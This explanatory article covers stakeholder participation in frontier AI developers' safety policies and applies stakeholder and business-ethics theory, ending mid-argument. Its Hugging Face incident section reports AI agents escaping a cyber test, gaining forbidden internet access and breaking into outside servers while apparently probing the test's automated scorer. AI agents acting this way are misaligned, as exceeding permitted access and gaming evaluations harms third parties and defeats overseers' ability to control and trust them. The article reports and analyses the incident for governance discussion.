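# Stakeholder participation in AI developers' safety policy decisions

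## Which safety decisions AI developers make, and who makes them

Stakeholder participation in AI safety policy means involving people other than a company's directors and managers in deciding how much risk the company may take with its most capable AI models. Broadly defined, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect a company's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. This includes employees, customers and governments, as well as people who have never used the company's products but would be harmed if, for example, a terrorist used one to make a weapon.

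Companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) set out many of these decisions in a safety policy, a published document that describes the severe risks the company tests for, the safeguards it applies and who signs off. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework. The developer still writes the text and chooses the thresholds.

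### What a safety policy settles

Each policy starts from a list of dangers, and the lists differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Applying these criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules. Google kept a version of it in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, as an exploratory threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling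 Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattack, which OpenAI and Google both track.

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer accepts that a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Google pairs its Critical Capability Levels with lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Developers decide where to set each threshold and, separately, whether a model has crossed it. For the second decision, OpenAI starts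 with automated tests and then weighs all the evidence. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which it intends to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI systems. Anthropic decided that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors kept the overall pace steady or slowed it. The threshold helps determine when Anthropic must send a heavily redacted risk report to outside reviewers, so revising the definition also affects when outside review is required.

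Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to choose safeguards and decide whether they are good enough for release. Some safeguards restrict use: the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors flag suspicious accounts, and only customers whose identity the company has checked get the most sensitive capabilities. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any restrictions. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable takes judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis and that it balances safety with innovation.

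All three companies' policies allow exceptions to the default. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google may treat weak protections on other firms' public models as a reason to accept the remaining risk of its own, and it may skip a full capability assessment for small releases to trusted testers. Both companies decide internally whether the conditions are met. Anthropic may also argue that its model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. But when that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs approval from the board and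 from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no share in Anthropic's profits.

The power to amend the policy is the most important, because whoever holds it can change any of the arrangements described above. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, the first a comprehensive rewrite. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and submits the new version to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name.

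OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach when adding a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version in August, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

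### The default decision-makers

A shareholder owns part of a company and usually has a claim on its profits and a vote in choosing its directors. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the managers, whom it can replace. Each director has a legal duty to take reasonable care over decisions and to put the company's interests ahead of private ones. American courts have generally treated an ordinary company's interests as those of its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, directors must also weigh other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Directors' duties do not give employees, users or members of the public a vote in either kind of company.

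At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the development or deployment of a model goes ahead. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of the company's models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The company "will usually also" seek comments from trusted outsiders. The two executives then determine whether the assessment is adequate, make their decision, and send it to the board and the Trust with the report and the internal feedback. Outside the special case of marginal risk analysis, the policy requires only that directors and trustees be told of the decision after it is made. The board can still choose to use its ordinary power over the chief executive.

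OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can act without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

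After its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added more stages to this process. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The advisory group may review the resulting determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee, which according to the post is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its own standards. This example is evidence that an internal process can stop a release despite real commercial cost, but it gives outsiders little information about how to influence that process.

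Google's policy allows the release of a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not name an officer or committee. The governance section, added in version 3.1 in April 2026, is a single paragraph on clearly allocated responsibilities, legal and safety reviews, and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes other changes but finds this section thin and the framework as a whole still dependent on internal judgment. A civil society group that wanted to write to the decision-maker could not learn from the policy who that is.

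Under the Frontier AI Framework that METR examined in 2025, Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if no mitigation was possible. Meta has since assessed its model Muse Spark under what it calls its updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it describes as defining threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds. Meta does not specify in that description which officer or committee makes the final decision.

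### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the nearest thing to a common standard for these policies. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China. The commitments are voluntary. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

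Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published policy. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not.

Two of the eight numbered commitments directly concern participation. Under Commitment II, companies set the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and they should do so "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta is the United States. The text does not specify who else counts as a trusted actor, so each company decides. Commitment II does not entitle other governments to be consulted, even though their citizens may bear the same risk.

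In Commitment VIII, a signatory promises to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. The commitment doesn't require a signatory to involve anyone, so a company could keep it by stating that it involves no outsiders.

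### How companies answer Commitment VIII

The companies mostly describe outside involvement in risk assessment as being at their discretion. OpenAI will work with third parties to test a model's dangerous capabilities if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Its advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion. When choosing which risks to track, OpenAI takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and the United States government and its partners. Google brings in external experts "as needed" and may engage governments. Anthropic comes closest to making outside involvement an obligation. It must obtain an external review whenever the Trust asks for one, and also when a Risk Report both covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers could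 not judge its conclusions.

The companies provide for less outside input on whether the framework itself is adequate. Google's annual review draws on outside research and information from industry forums. OpenAI says external consultations and published research helped shape version 2 of its framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lack a stated procedure for outsiders to object to a threshold and get an answer, although Anthropic concedes that third parties would ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

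Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The review does not assess whether the results were safe. OpenAI investigates reports of non-compliance itself and has outside auditors check its security controls. Google assesses its own adherence to its policy.

None of the three policies names civil society groups or the general public as participants in these decisions. The policies mention members of the public as readers of published reports and as people who might earn a bounty for finding a way past a safeguard.

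In the December 2025 edition of its report, METR found accountability measures in all twelve policies it reviewed. It counted both internal and external oversight, however, so the total does not show how many of the policies give outsiders a role. The edition also predates the current Anthropic and Google policies.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues independently graded sixteen companies on eight related commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. Nine of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments. The researchers broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information with government, and gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Wang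 and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a low score may have acted without publishing evidence, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Seoul Commitment VIII, however, promises only an explanation, so a company that doesn't give one hasn't met it.

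## Who counts as a stakeholder

The Seoul commitments leave each company to choose which outsiders to involve. Management scholars have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. In 1963 an internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute used the word "stakeholders" for the groups an organisation could not survive without, including shareowners, employees, lenders and society. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, traced the idea from that memorandum to the planning theorist William Dill, who argued in 1975 that outsiders were starting to seek an active role in companies' decisions, not just influence over them.

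Scholars still disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. In *Stakeholder theory*, Barney, Freeman and Harrison cite six attempts to set the theory's limits and conclude that none is universally accepted. The definition matters for AI developers because a strict one can exclude most of the people a dangerous model could harm.

### Broad and narrow definitions

R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* broadly defines a stakeholder as a group or individual that "can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives", and most later writers start from this definition. A regulator is a stakeholder in an AI developer because it can delay a release. A hospital that has never bought an AI product is a stakeholder if criminals use the developer's model to attack its computers.

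The first half of the definition also covers opponents. Freeman and Reed, who used almost the same wording a year earlier, included competitors and protest groups, and argued that managers must plan for hostile groups as well as friendly ones. By this reasoning, a foreign spy agency that wants to steal a model's weights is a stakeholder in the developer's security policy, even though no developer would invite it to help write it. The broad definition therefore identifies whom a company has to think about, but deciding whether the company owes them anything takes further moral argument.

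Freeman and Reed also doubted that every stakeholder should take part in decisions. They knew of public utilities that had successfully used stakeholder advisory groups when setting rates. But they had not examined enough cases to recommend such participation without qualification, and they thought it would sometimes be a strategic mistake.

Narrow definitions require a closer tie to the company. Freeman and Reed's narrow version covers only those the organisation depends on to survive, such as employees, shareowners, key government agencies, and certain suppliers and lenders. Another version counts only parties that have a contract with the company. For an AI developer, the contract version includes employees, investors, suppliers of computing power, paying users, and people who use a free chatbot after accepting its terms of service. It leaves out the hospital and any campaign group, and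 it includes a government only if it is a customer or has some other agreement with the developer.

In 1994 Max Clarkson, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, proposed defining stakeholders by what they have at risk. Voluntary stakeholders have put something of value into a company and could lose it. Examples are an investor, an employee who has built a career there, and a business that has reorganised its work around the developer's model. A definition limited to them would be about as narrow as the contractual one. But Clarkson also recognised involuntary stakeholders, whom a company's activities put at risk without their agreement. Including them makes the hospital a stakeholder again but still excludes the spy agency, which has nothing at risk.

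Clarkson (1995), in *A Stakeholder Framework for Analyzing and Evaluating Corporate Social Performance*, later concluded from more than 70 field studies carried out between 1983 and 1993 that companies manage relationships with particular stakeholder groups rather than with society as a whole. This helps explain why managers prefer short lists of stakeholders. A company can meet with its largest customers, but it is much less clear who could represent society. Freeman also used a short list at a webinar on AI ethics, where he spoke of companies' accountability to customers, suppliers, employees and "the communities in which we operate" (Glinska, *In Brave New World Of AI*). It is hard to say where those communities end when anyone with an internet connection can use a developer's models.

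### Descriptive, instrumental and normative claims

Writers disagree partly because they use stakeholder theory for different purposes. In 1995 the business scholars Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished three kinds of claim that earlier work had often mixed together.

A descriptive claim is about how companies behave, such as "OpenAI may ask independent experts for an opinion on a safety decision, but its own leadership makes the decision."

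An instrumental claim links how a company treats its stakeholders to a result the company wants. One such claim is that a developer will have fewer costly incidents if it lets outside security researchers test its safeguards before a release.

A normative claim is about what companies ought to do, such as "A developer should consider the people its models could harm, even when it gains nothing by doing so."

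Each kind of claim needs different support. Published policies and records of past decisions can confirm the claim about OpenAI. Testing the claim about security researchers would require comparing developers that included them with developers that did not. Only about a dozen companies have published safety policies, so it would be hard to rule out other explanations for any difference. Evidence about companies' conduct or profits cannot settle the claim about what a developer should do, because even if every developer ignored the hospital and prospered, a critic could still argue that they had treated it wrongly.

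Donaldson and Preston held that the normative claim is the foundation of stakeholder theory. According to TheorizeIt's reference page *Stakeholder theory*, this means that stakeholders' interests have value in themselves, whether or not attending to them improves the company's performance. A developer that cites its many consultations has made a descriptive claim, and it would need a separate argument to show that it consulted the right people.

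### Which stakeholders managers notice

The broad definition produces a list far longer than any management team could deal with. In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of which parties on that list managers notice. They used the word "salience" for the priority that managers give to competing claims, and they argued that it depends on whether managers believe a party has three attributes:

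- **Power** is the ability to get a company to do something it would not otherwise do, whether through force, money or reputation.
- **Legitimacy** is a general perception that the party's claim is proper by the standards of the surrounding society.
- **Urgency** means that the claim is very important to the party and that delay would be unacceptable to it.

If each attribute is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. A party with none of the three is not a stakeholder under this model. Mitchell, Agle and Wood named the other seven.

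| Attributes | Class | Predicted salience |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | Dormant | Low |
| Legitimacy only | Discretionary | Low |
| Urgency only | Demanding | Low |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Moderate |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Moderate |
| All three | Definitive | High |

A party can move from one class to another. Mitchell, Agle and Wood's example of dependent stakeholders was the residents and wildlife harmed by the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Their claims were legitimate and urgent, but they had little power of their own and relied on the state government and the courts to act for them.

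The model applies to a decision OpenAI faced when Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had paused some training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% more computing power. The pause and the extra computing gave some stakeholders more reason than others to object to these precautions.

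The table below applies the salience model to an American developer deciding whether to release an AI model with strong cyber capabilities. The ratings are illustrative, because salience depends on how the developer's managers see each party.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes: the developer needs their skills and they can leave | Yes: they do the work and may carry out the release | Usually low, unless staff object before the launch | Dominant |
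| Investors | Yes: they supply money, and shareholders usually help elect directors | Yes: they own part of the company | High: delay postpones revenue and a rival may release first | Definitive |
| Paying users | Low for an individual | Yes: they have a contract | Low: most can keep using the current model | Discretionary |
| Home government | Yes: it can investigate the developer and change the law | Yes: it is responsible for national security | High: attackers could use the model against the country's networks | Definitive |
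| Foreign government with a small market | Low: the developer can do without its business | Yes: it is protecting its citizens | High: its networks face the same attackers | Dependent |
| People who never use the product | Low: they have no purchases to withdraw and are hard to organise | Yes: they have not agreed to the risk | High, if managers expect attacks on services these people rely on | Dependent |

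Small changes in the facts can change how a stakeholder is classified. The European Union controls access to a large market, so it has power that a small country lacks and would be a definitive stakeholder. A business customer that spends heavily would be dominant. If managers do not expect attacks on public services, people who never use the product drop to the discretionary class, even though the danger to them is the same.

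The stakeholder model predicts whom managers will attend to, not whom they ought to attend to. In the table, investors rank above people who never use the product because investors have power, but power has no bearing on whose loss is worse. An investor may lose money if the developer delays the release, while a patient may die if criminals use the AI model to shut down a hospital. A blackmailer who has stolen the AI model's weights and set a deadline would have power and urgency, and so would rank above an ordinary paying user. Legitimacy sounds the most moral of the attributes, but it depends on what a society regards as proper, and a society can be wrong.

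The preference for home governments in the Seoul commitments fits the prediction. But governments announced those commitments, so the wording may reflect diplomacy more than company managers' priorities. The model also simplifies by counting each attribute equally. According to *Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years*, a review of the 1997 article's influence, explaining how managers identify stakeholders and judge their importance remains a challenge.

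### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws and had not applied all the safeguards it uses on its public products. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

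OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. By this account, the agents chose Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there, and nobody at OpenAI selected it as a target.

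The investigators looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the explanation for the test's weaker protection comes largely from OpenAI. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since said that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The decision about how to run the test had serious consequences for a company that had no part in making it.

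The definitions differ on whether Hugging Face was a stakeholder in that decision. A contractual definition would count it only if it had an agreement with OpenAI, even though its exposure to the attack did not depend on one. It was not a stakeholder in Freeman and Reed's narrow sense, because OpenAI did not depend on it for survival. It had not put anything at risk in OpenAI, so it was not one of Clarkson's voluntary stakeholders, but it fits his description of an involuntary one.

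Freeman's definition is broad, but on a strict reading it leaves out people harmed by an accident, because they are not affected by the "achievement" of the company's objectives. Hugging Face could be left out for this reason, since OpenAI's objective was to measure what its models could do and the break-in was a by-product of the attempt. To be useful in discussing safety, the definition has to cover the effects of pursuing an objective, including failures along the way.

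Freeman and Reed's 1983 definition also required a stakeholder to be an "identifiable" group or individual, a condition that the 1984 wording dropped. Hugging Face was a well-known company, but before the test nobody could have identified it as the agents' target. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, so a complete list of the companies at risk would have needed to include that customer too.

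Although OpenAI could not have foreseen the specific victim, by July it could have identified a class of possible victims, the operators of online services that the agents could reach if they escaped. In late May, an internal team had observed agents gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' earlier communications were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

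Bobby Parmar, a business ethicist who spoke at the same webinar as Freeman, argued that engineers should identify the stakeholders in a technology, and how it affects them, from the start of development. For a test of this kind, they could do this only by considering types of people and organisations. A developer could have consulted security specialists who understand the risks to online services in general, although it could not have asked Hugging Face for its view of the test.

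The salience model fits the timing of OpenAI's attention. Before the attack, Hugging Face had made no claim about the test for OpenAI's managers to notice. Once OpenAI had made the connection, Hugging Face had a plainly legitimate and urgent claim, and public attention gave it some power. It gained all three attributes within days, but only after the harm had happened.

### Future people and AI systems

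A decision made today could harm people who are not yet born, for instance if a model helped someone create a disease that spread for generations. They fit the second half of Freeman's broad definition if "affected" can include people who do not exist yet. They cannot sign a contract or invest in a company, so the narrow definitions exclude them, except perhaps as involuntary stakeholders. *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* argues that the theory cannot provide credible ethical principles for matters, such as the natural environment, that do not directly involve people who work in a business or deal with it. The same objection seems to apply to future people. A defender of the broad definition can reply that people's interests matter even if they cannot express them yet, and matter no less for that reason. In practice, someone alive today would have to speak for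 future people, who could never correct a representative who got their interests wrong.

The case for counting AI systems as stakeholders also rests on Freeman's wording, since they affect developers and are affected by them. A developer's decisions change its models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face affected OpenAI, which delayed some of its most important training as a result. Stakeholders also don't have to be human, since the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to have regard to a company's impact on the environment. The main objection is that changing something is different from benefiting or harming it. AI systems have no legal personality, and it is unclear what interests they have, if any. One proposal is that an AI agent's interest lies in carrying out its assigned tasks well, with proper maintenance and human oversight. If so, its interests would mostly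 coincide with the company's, and treating it as a stakeholder would add little to the company's decisions. A stronger case would need evidence that AI systems can fare well or badly in some way that matters for their own sake.

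## What a firm owes its stakeholders, and why

Writers who agree on who a company's stakeholders are may still disagree about what it owes them. The economist Milton Friedman argued that managers owe loyalty to the owners. Some writers have argued that managers should treat other groups well because doing so is profitable, because people have a right not to be used, or because the company has accepted those groups' contributions. These arguments differ in which groups they cover and in whether they support giving anyone a part in decisions.

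### Friedman's case for serving the owners

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, was answering executives who said that business had a "social conscience". His main argument runs as follows:

1. A corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and acts as their agent.
2. An agent should do what the people who hired him want, within the law and ethical custom.
3. Owners generally want to make as much money as possible.
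4. Therefore an executive should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

The third step is a generalisation to which Friedman allowed exceptions. People who set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school may want it to provide a service, and its manager should then pursue that aim. By the same reasoning, investors who knowingly buy into a company with a stated public purpose have instructed its managers to pursue that purpose as well as profit. Friedman also left executives free to follow their consciences at their own expense, such as by refusing to work for particular companies. The Mises Institute's *Burned at the Stake* defends a similar view of managers as shareholders' agents, starting from a natural right of people to go into business together.

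Friedman's other argument concerns political legitimacy:

1. An executive who pursues a social goal at the owners' expense is spending other people's money. It may also be the customers' money, if prices rise, or the employees', if wages fall.
2. Taking people's money for a public purpose that they did not choose amounts to taxing them.
3. Only people chosen through a political process should tax and decide how to spend the proceeds.
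4. Shareholders choose executives, directly or indirectly, to serve private interests.
5. Therefore executives should not pursue social goals at other people's expense.

He also objected on practical grounds that an executive may be an expert in running a company, but his appointment doesn't make him an expert on inflation, and he has no way to tell how much cost he may fairly impose on others to reduce it. Similarly, the head of an AI developer may know a great deal about the company's models but very little about how much risk the public would accept.

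A critic can answer that Friedman treated avoiding harm as if it were charity. One of his examples of misplaced responsibility is an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. But a factory that pollutes a river harms the people downstream, who have no vote on its directors. If it is wrong to spend shareholders' money without their consent, it seems at least as wrong to expose strangers to a risk for the shareholders' profit.

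Friedman answered that government should handle such problems. In his ideal market, all cooperation is voluntary, and anyone who would not benefit can decline to take part. He accepted that this is not always feasible and that some matters need a political decision. But he rejected on principle the complaint that urgent problems cannot wait for slow political processes, because he thought people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to achieve the same goals by undemocratic means.

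His position therefore depends on governments making adequate rules in time. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, doubts that they do so without a struggle. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit, and argues that companies have pressed governments to relax the rules that restrain them. He compares business under weak regulation to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half.

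### The instrumental case

Friedman had no objection to treating stakeholders well when it pays. He gave the example of a large employer in a small town that spends money on local amenities. The spending may attract better workers, lower the wage bill and reduce theft and sabotage. He thought it was honest to call this self-interest and close to fraud to call it social responsibility. Many supporters of stakeholder management make the same point more warmly:

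1. Managers should maximise the company's value over the long run.
2. The company's value depends on the cooperation of employees, customers, suppliers, governments and others.
3. These groups cooperate less with a company that treats them badly, and the loss usually costs more than treating them well would have.
4. Therefore managers should usually treat them well.

The law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, call this "enlightened shareholder value" and conclude that it is no different from ordinary shareholder value in concept or in practice. Its supporters can accept that and still argue that short-sighted managers need reminding to consider stakeholders. A more serious problem is that the argument gives managers no reason to protect people whose treatment doesn't affect the company's value.

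An example with invented figures shows how large the resulting gap can be. A release would earn an AI developer $2 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is therefore $5 billion (0.1% of $5 trillion). But the developer is worth $1 trillion, so even if the courts made it pay as much as it could, it would lose at most $1 trillion, and its expected loss is only $1 billion.

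| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected result | $1 billion gain | $3 billion loss |

The developer gains from the release, but society as a whole loses on average. For simplicity, the table counts only the developer's earnings as a benefit. If users also gained more than $3 billion from the model, society would gain on average, although the people who gained might not be the people at risk.

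The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. A party is judgment proof if its assets do not cover the damages it owes. Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care or buy liability insurance, and too much reason to engage in risky activity.

The cap on losses also affects which precautions are worth buying for the developer. In the example, the developer would pay up to $1 billion for a safeguard that removed the danger, although society should be willing to pay up to $5 billion. The developer would pay nothing for an emergency plan that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, because either amount would bankrupt it. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore spend too little on preventing disasters and nothing on making the largest ones smaller.

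The $1 trillion already includes the value of the developer's reputation and future business, so counting the reputational damage from a disaster does not close the gap. A better argument for the instrumental case is that someone who owns shares across the whole stock market would lose money on many other companies in a $5 trillion disaster, and so has a financial reason to oppose the release. But that shareholder would have to know about the decision and have some influence over it, and people who own no shares would still be unprotected.

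Governments can also narrow the gap by requiring dangerous businesses to hold more assets or buy insurance, although an insurer would need enough money to cover the largest claims. Strine would go further by making a company whose AI harms others liable at first without proof of carelessness. If the company at the top of the corporate chain could not pay, its individual investors would have to. He rejects the common theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, because in his experience they often recover more than they invested from companies that never pay for the damage their products cause. On that view, the example is too favorable to the developer, since victims may be unable to recover the dividends it paid before the disaster.

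### The Kantian case

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat other people merely as means to our ends. *Kant Incorporated*, a study of his thought on corporations, applies another of his principles, that no citizen should have greater legal rights than any other. According to the study, corporations threaten this equality because some people in every corporation exercise its legal powers without the liability they would face as private individuals. On this view, capping losses is unfair as well as inefficient.

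In the 1980s R. Edward Freeman and the sociologist William Evan used the rule about means to argue for participation. A passage from Freeman's statement of the theory says that each stakeholder group "has a right not to be treated as a means to some end" and must therefore help determine the company's future direction. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have a right not to be treated merely as means to someone else's ends.
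2. A company treats people merely as means if it makes decisions that substantially affect their welfare without letting them take part.
3. A company's decisions substantially affect its employees, customers, suppliers, owners and local communities.
4. Therefore all these groups must take part in the decisions that substantially affect them.

Evan and Freeman also held that a company is responsible for the effects of its actions on others. They proposed a board with representatives of all five groups and a director to look after the company itself. Managers would owe loyalty to all the groups. Evan and Freeman make the strongest demand for participation in this debate, because stakeholders would have seats on the body that makes the decisions, and a company could not meet that demand by holding a meeting and ignoring what people said.

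A firm may affect people without using them. Alberti, Güth and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing stakeholder participation as “egalitarian bidding”*, point out that a person who can easily leave a company has something close to a veto. An employee who could easily find another job and chooses to stay has arguably agreed to how the company is run. They also doubt that taking part in a decision always prevents a person from being used merely as a means. A taxi driver who can refuse a passenger is not merely a means of getting that passenger home. If a group of drivers assigns passengers by majority vote, an outvoted driver has taken part in the decision but may still have to serve someone else's ends.

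Alberti and colleagues supply much of the reply themselves. Employees can lose a lot by leaving, especially if their skills are useful mainly to one employer. Contracts also can't cover every decision a company will face, so employees may need a say in what their contracts leave open. An engineer who joined an AI developer three years ago could not have agreed to the risks of a model that nobody had yet imagined.

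Their analysis also shows that Friedman and Freeman are closer than they look. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote that the appropriate means are free discussion and voluntary cooperation, with unanimity as the ideal. *Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model* criticises Freeman for resting his theory on the same moral foundation as the classic theory of the firm. The two men disagree about where consent is needed. Friedman thought it enough for citizens to settle the rules of the market and then make their own contracts, while Freeman thought that people also need a say inside the company. A hospital that criminals attack with an AI model is a hard case for both views, since it has no contract with the developer and no seat on its board. Alberti and colleagues set aside stakeholders without contracts and work out a procedure only for employees.

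The hospital raises a further problem for the Kantian case, because the developer has exposed the hospital to danger as a side effect rather than used it as a means. Evan and Freeman could appeal to their other principle, that a company is responsible for its effects on others. That is a good reason for the developer to prevent the harm or pay for it, but a weaker reason to give the hospital a vote, because a company can take responsibility for an effect without sharing the decision that caused it. To justify participation, a Kantian would have to add that nobody may impose a serious risk on people without a procedure they could reasonably accept.

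The philosopher Norman Bowie writes in *A Kantian Theory of Capitalism* that Freeman's interest in pragmatism later distanced him from Kant. Bowie, who with Tom Beauchamp published Evan and Freeman's essay in a textbook, also thought that a Kantian account of stakeholder relationships was not yet a complete Kantian theory of the corporation.

### The fairness case

Robert Phillips, a business ethicist, offered a different foundation in 1997. He started from a principle that the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls had used to explain why citizens should do their share in a cooperative society:

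1. Anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme owes fair treatment to the people whose contributions or sacrifices make it work, in proportion to the benefits accepted.
2. A company is a cooperative scheme, and it voluntarily accepts contributions from employees, investors, customers, suppliers and others.
3. Therefore the company owes these contributors fair treatment, beyond what it owes to everyone.

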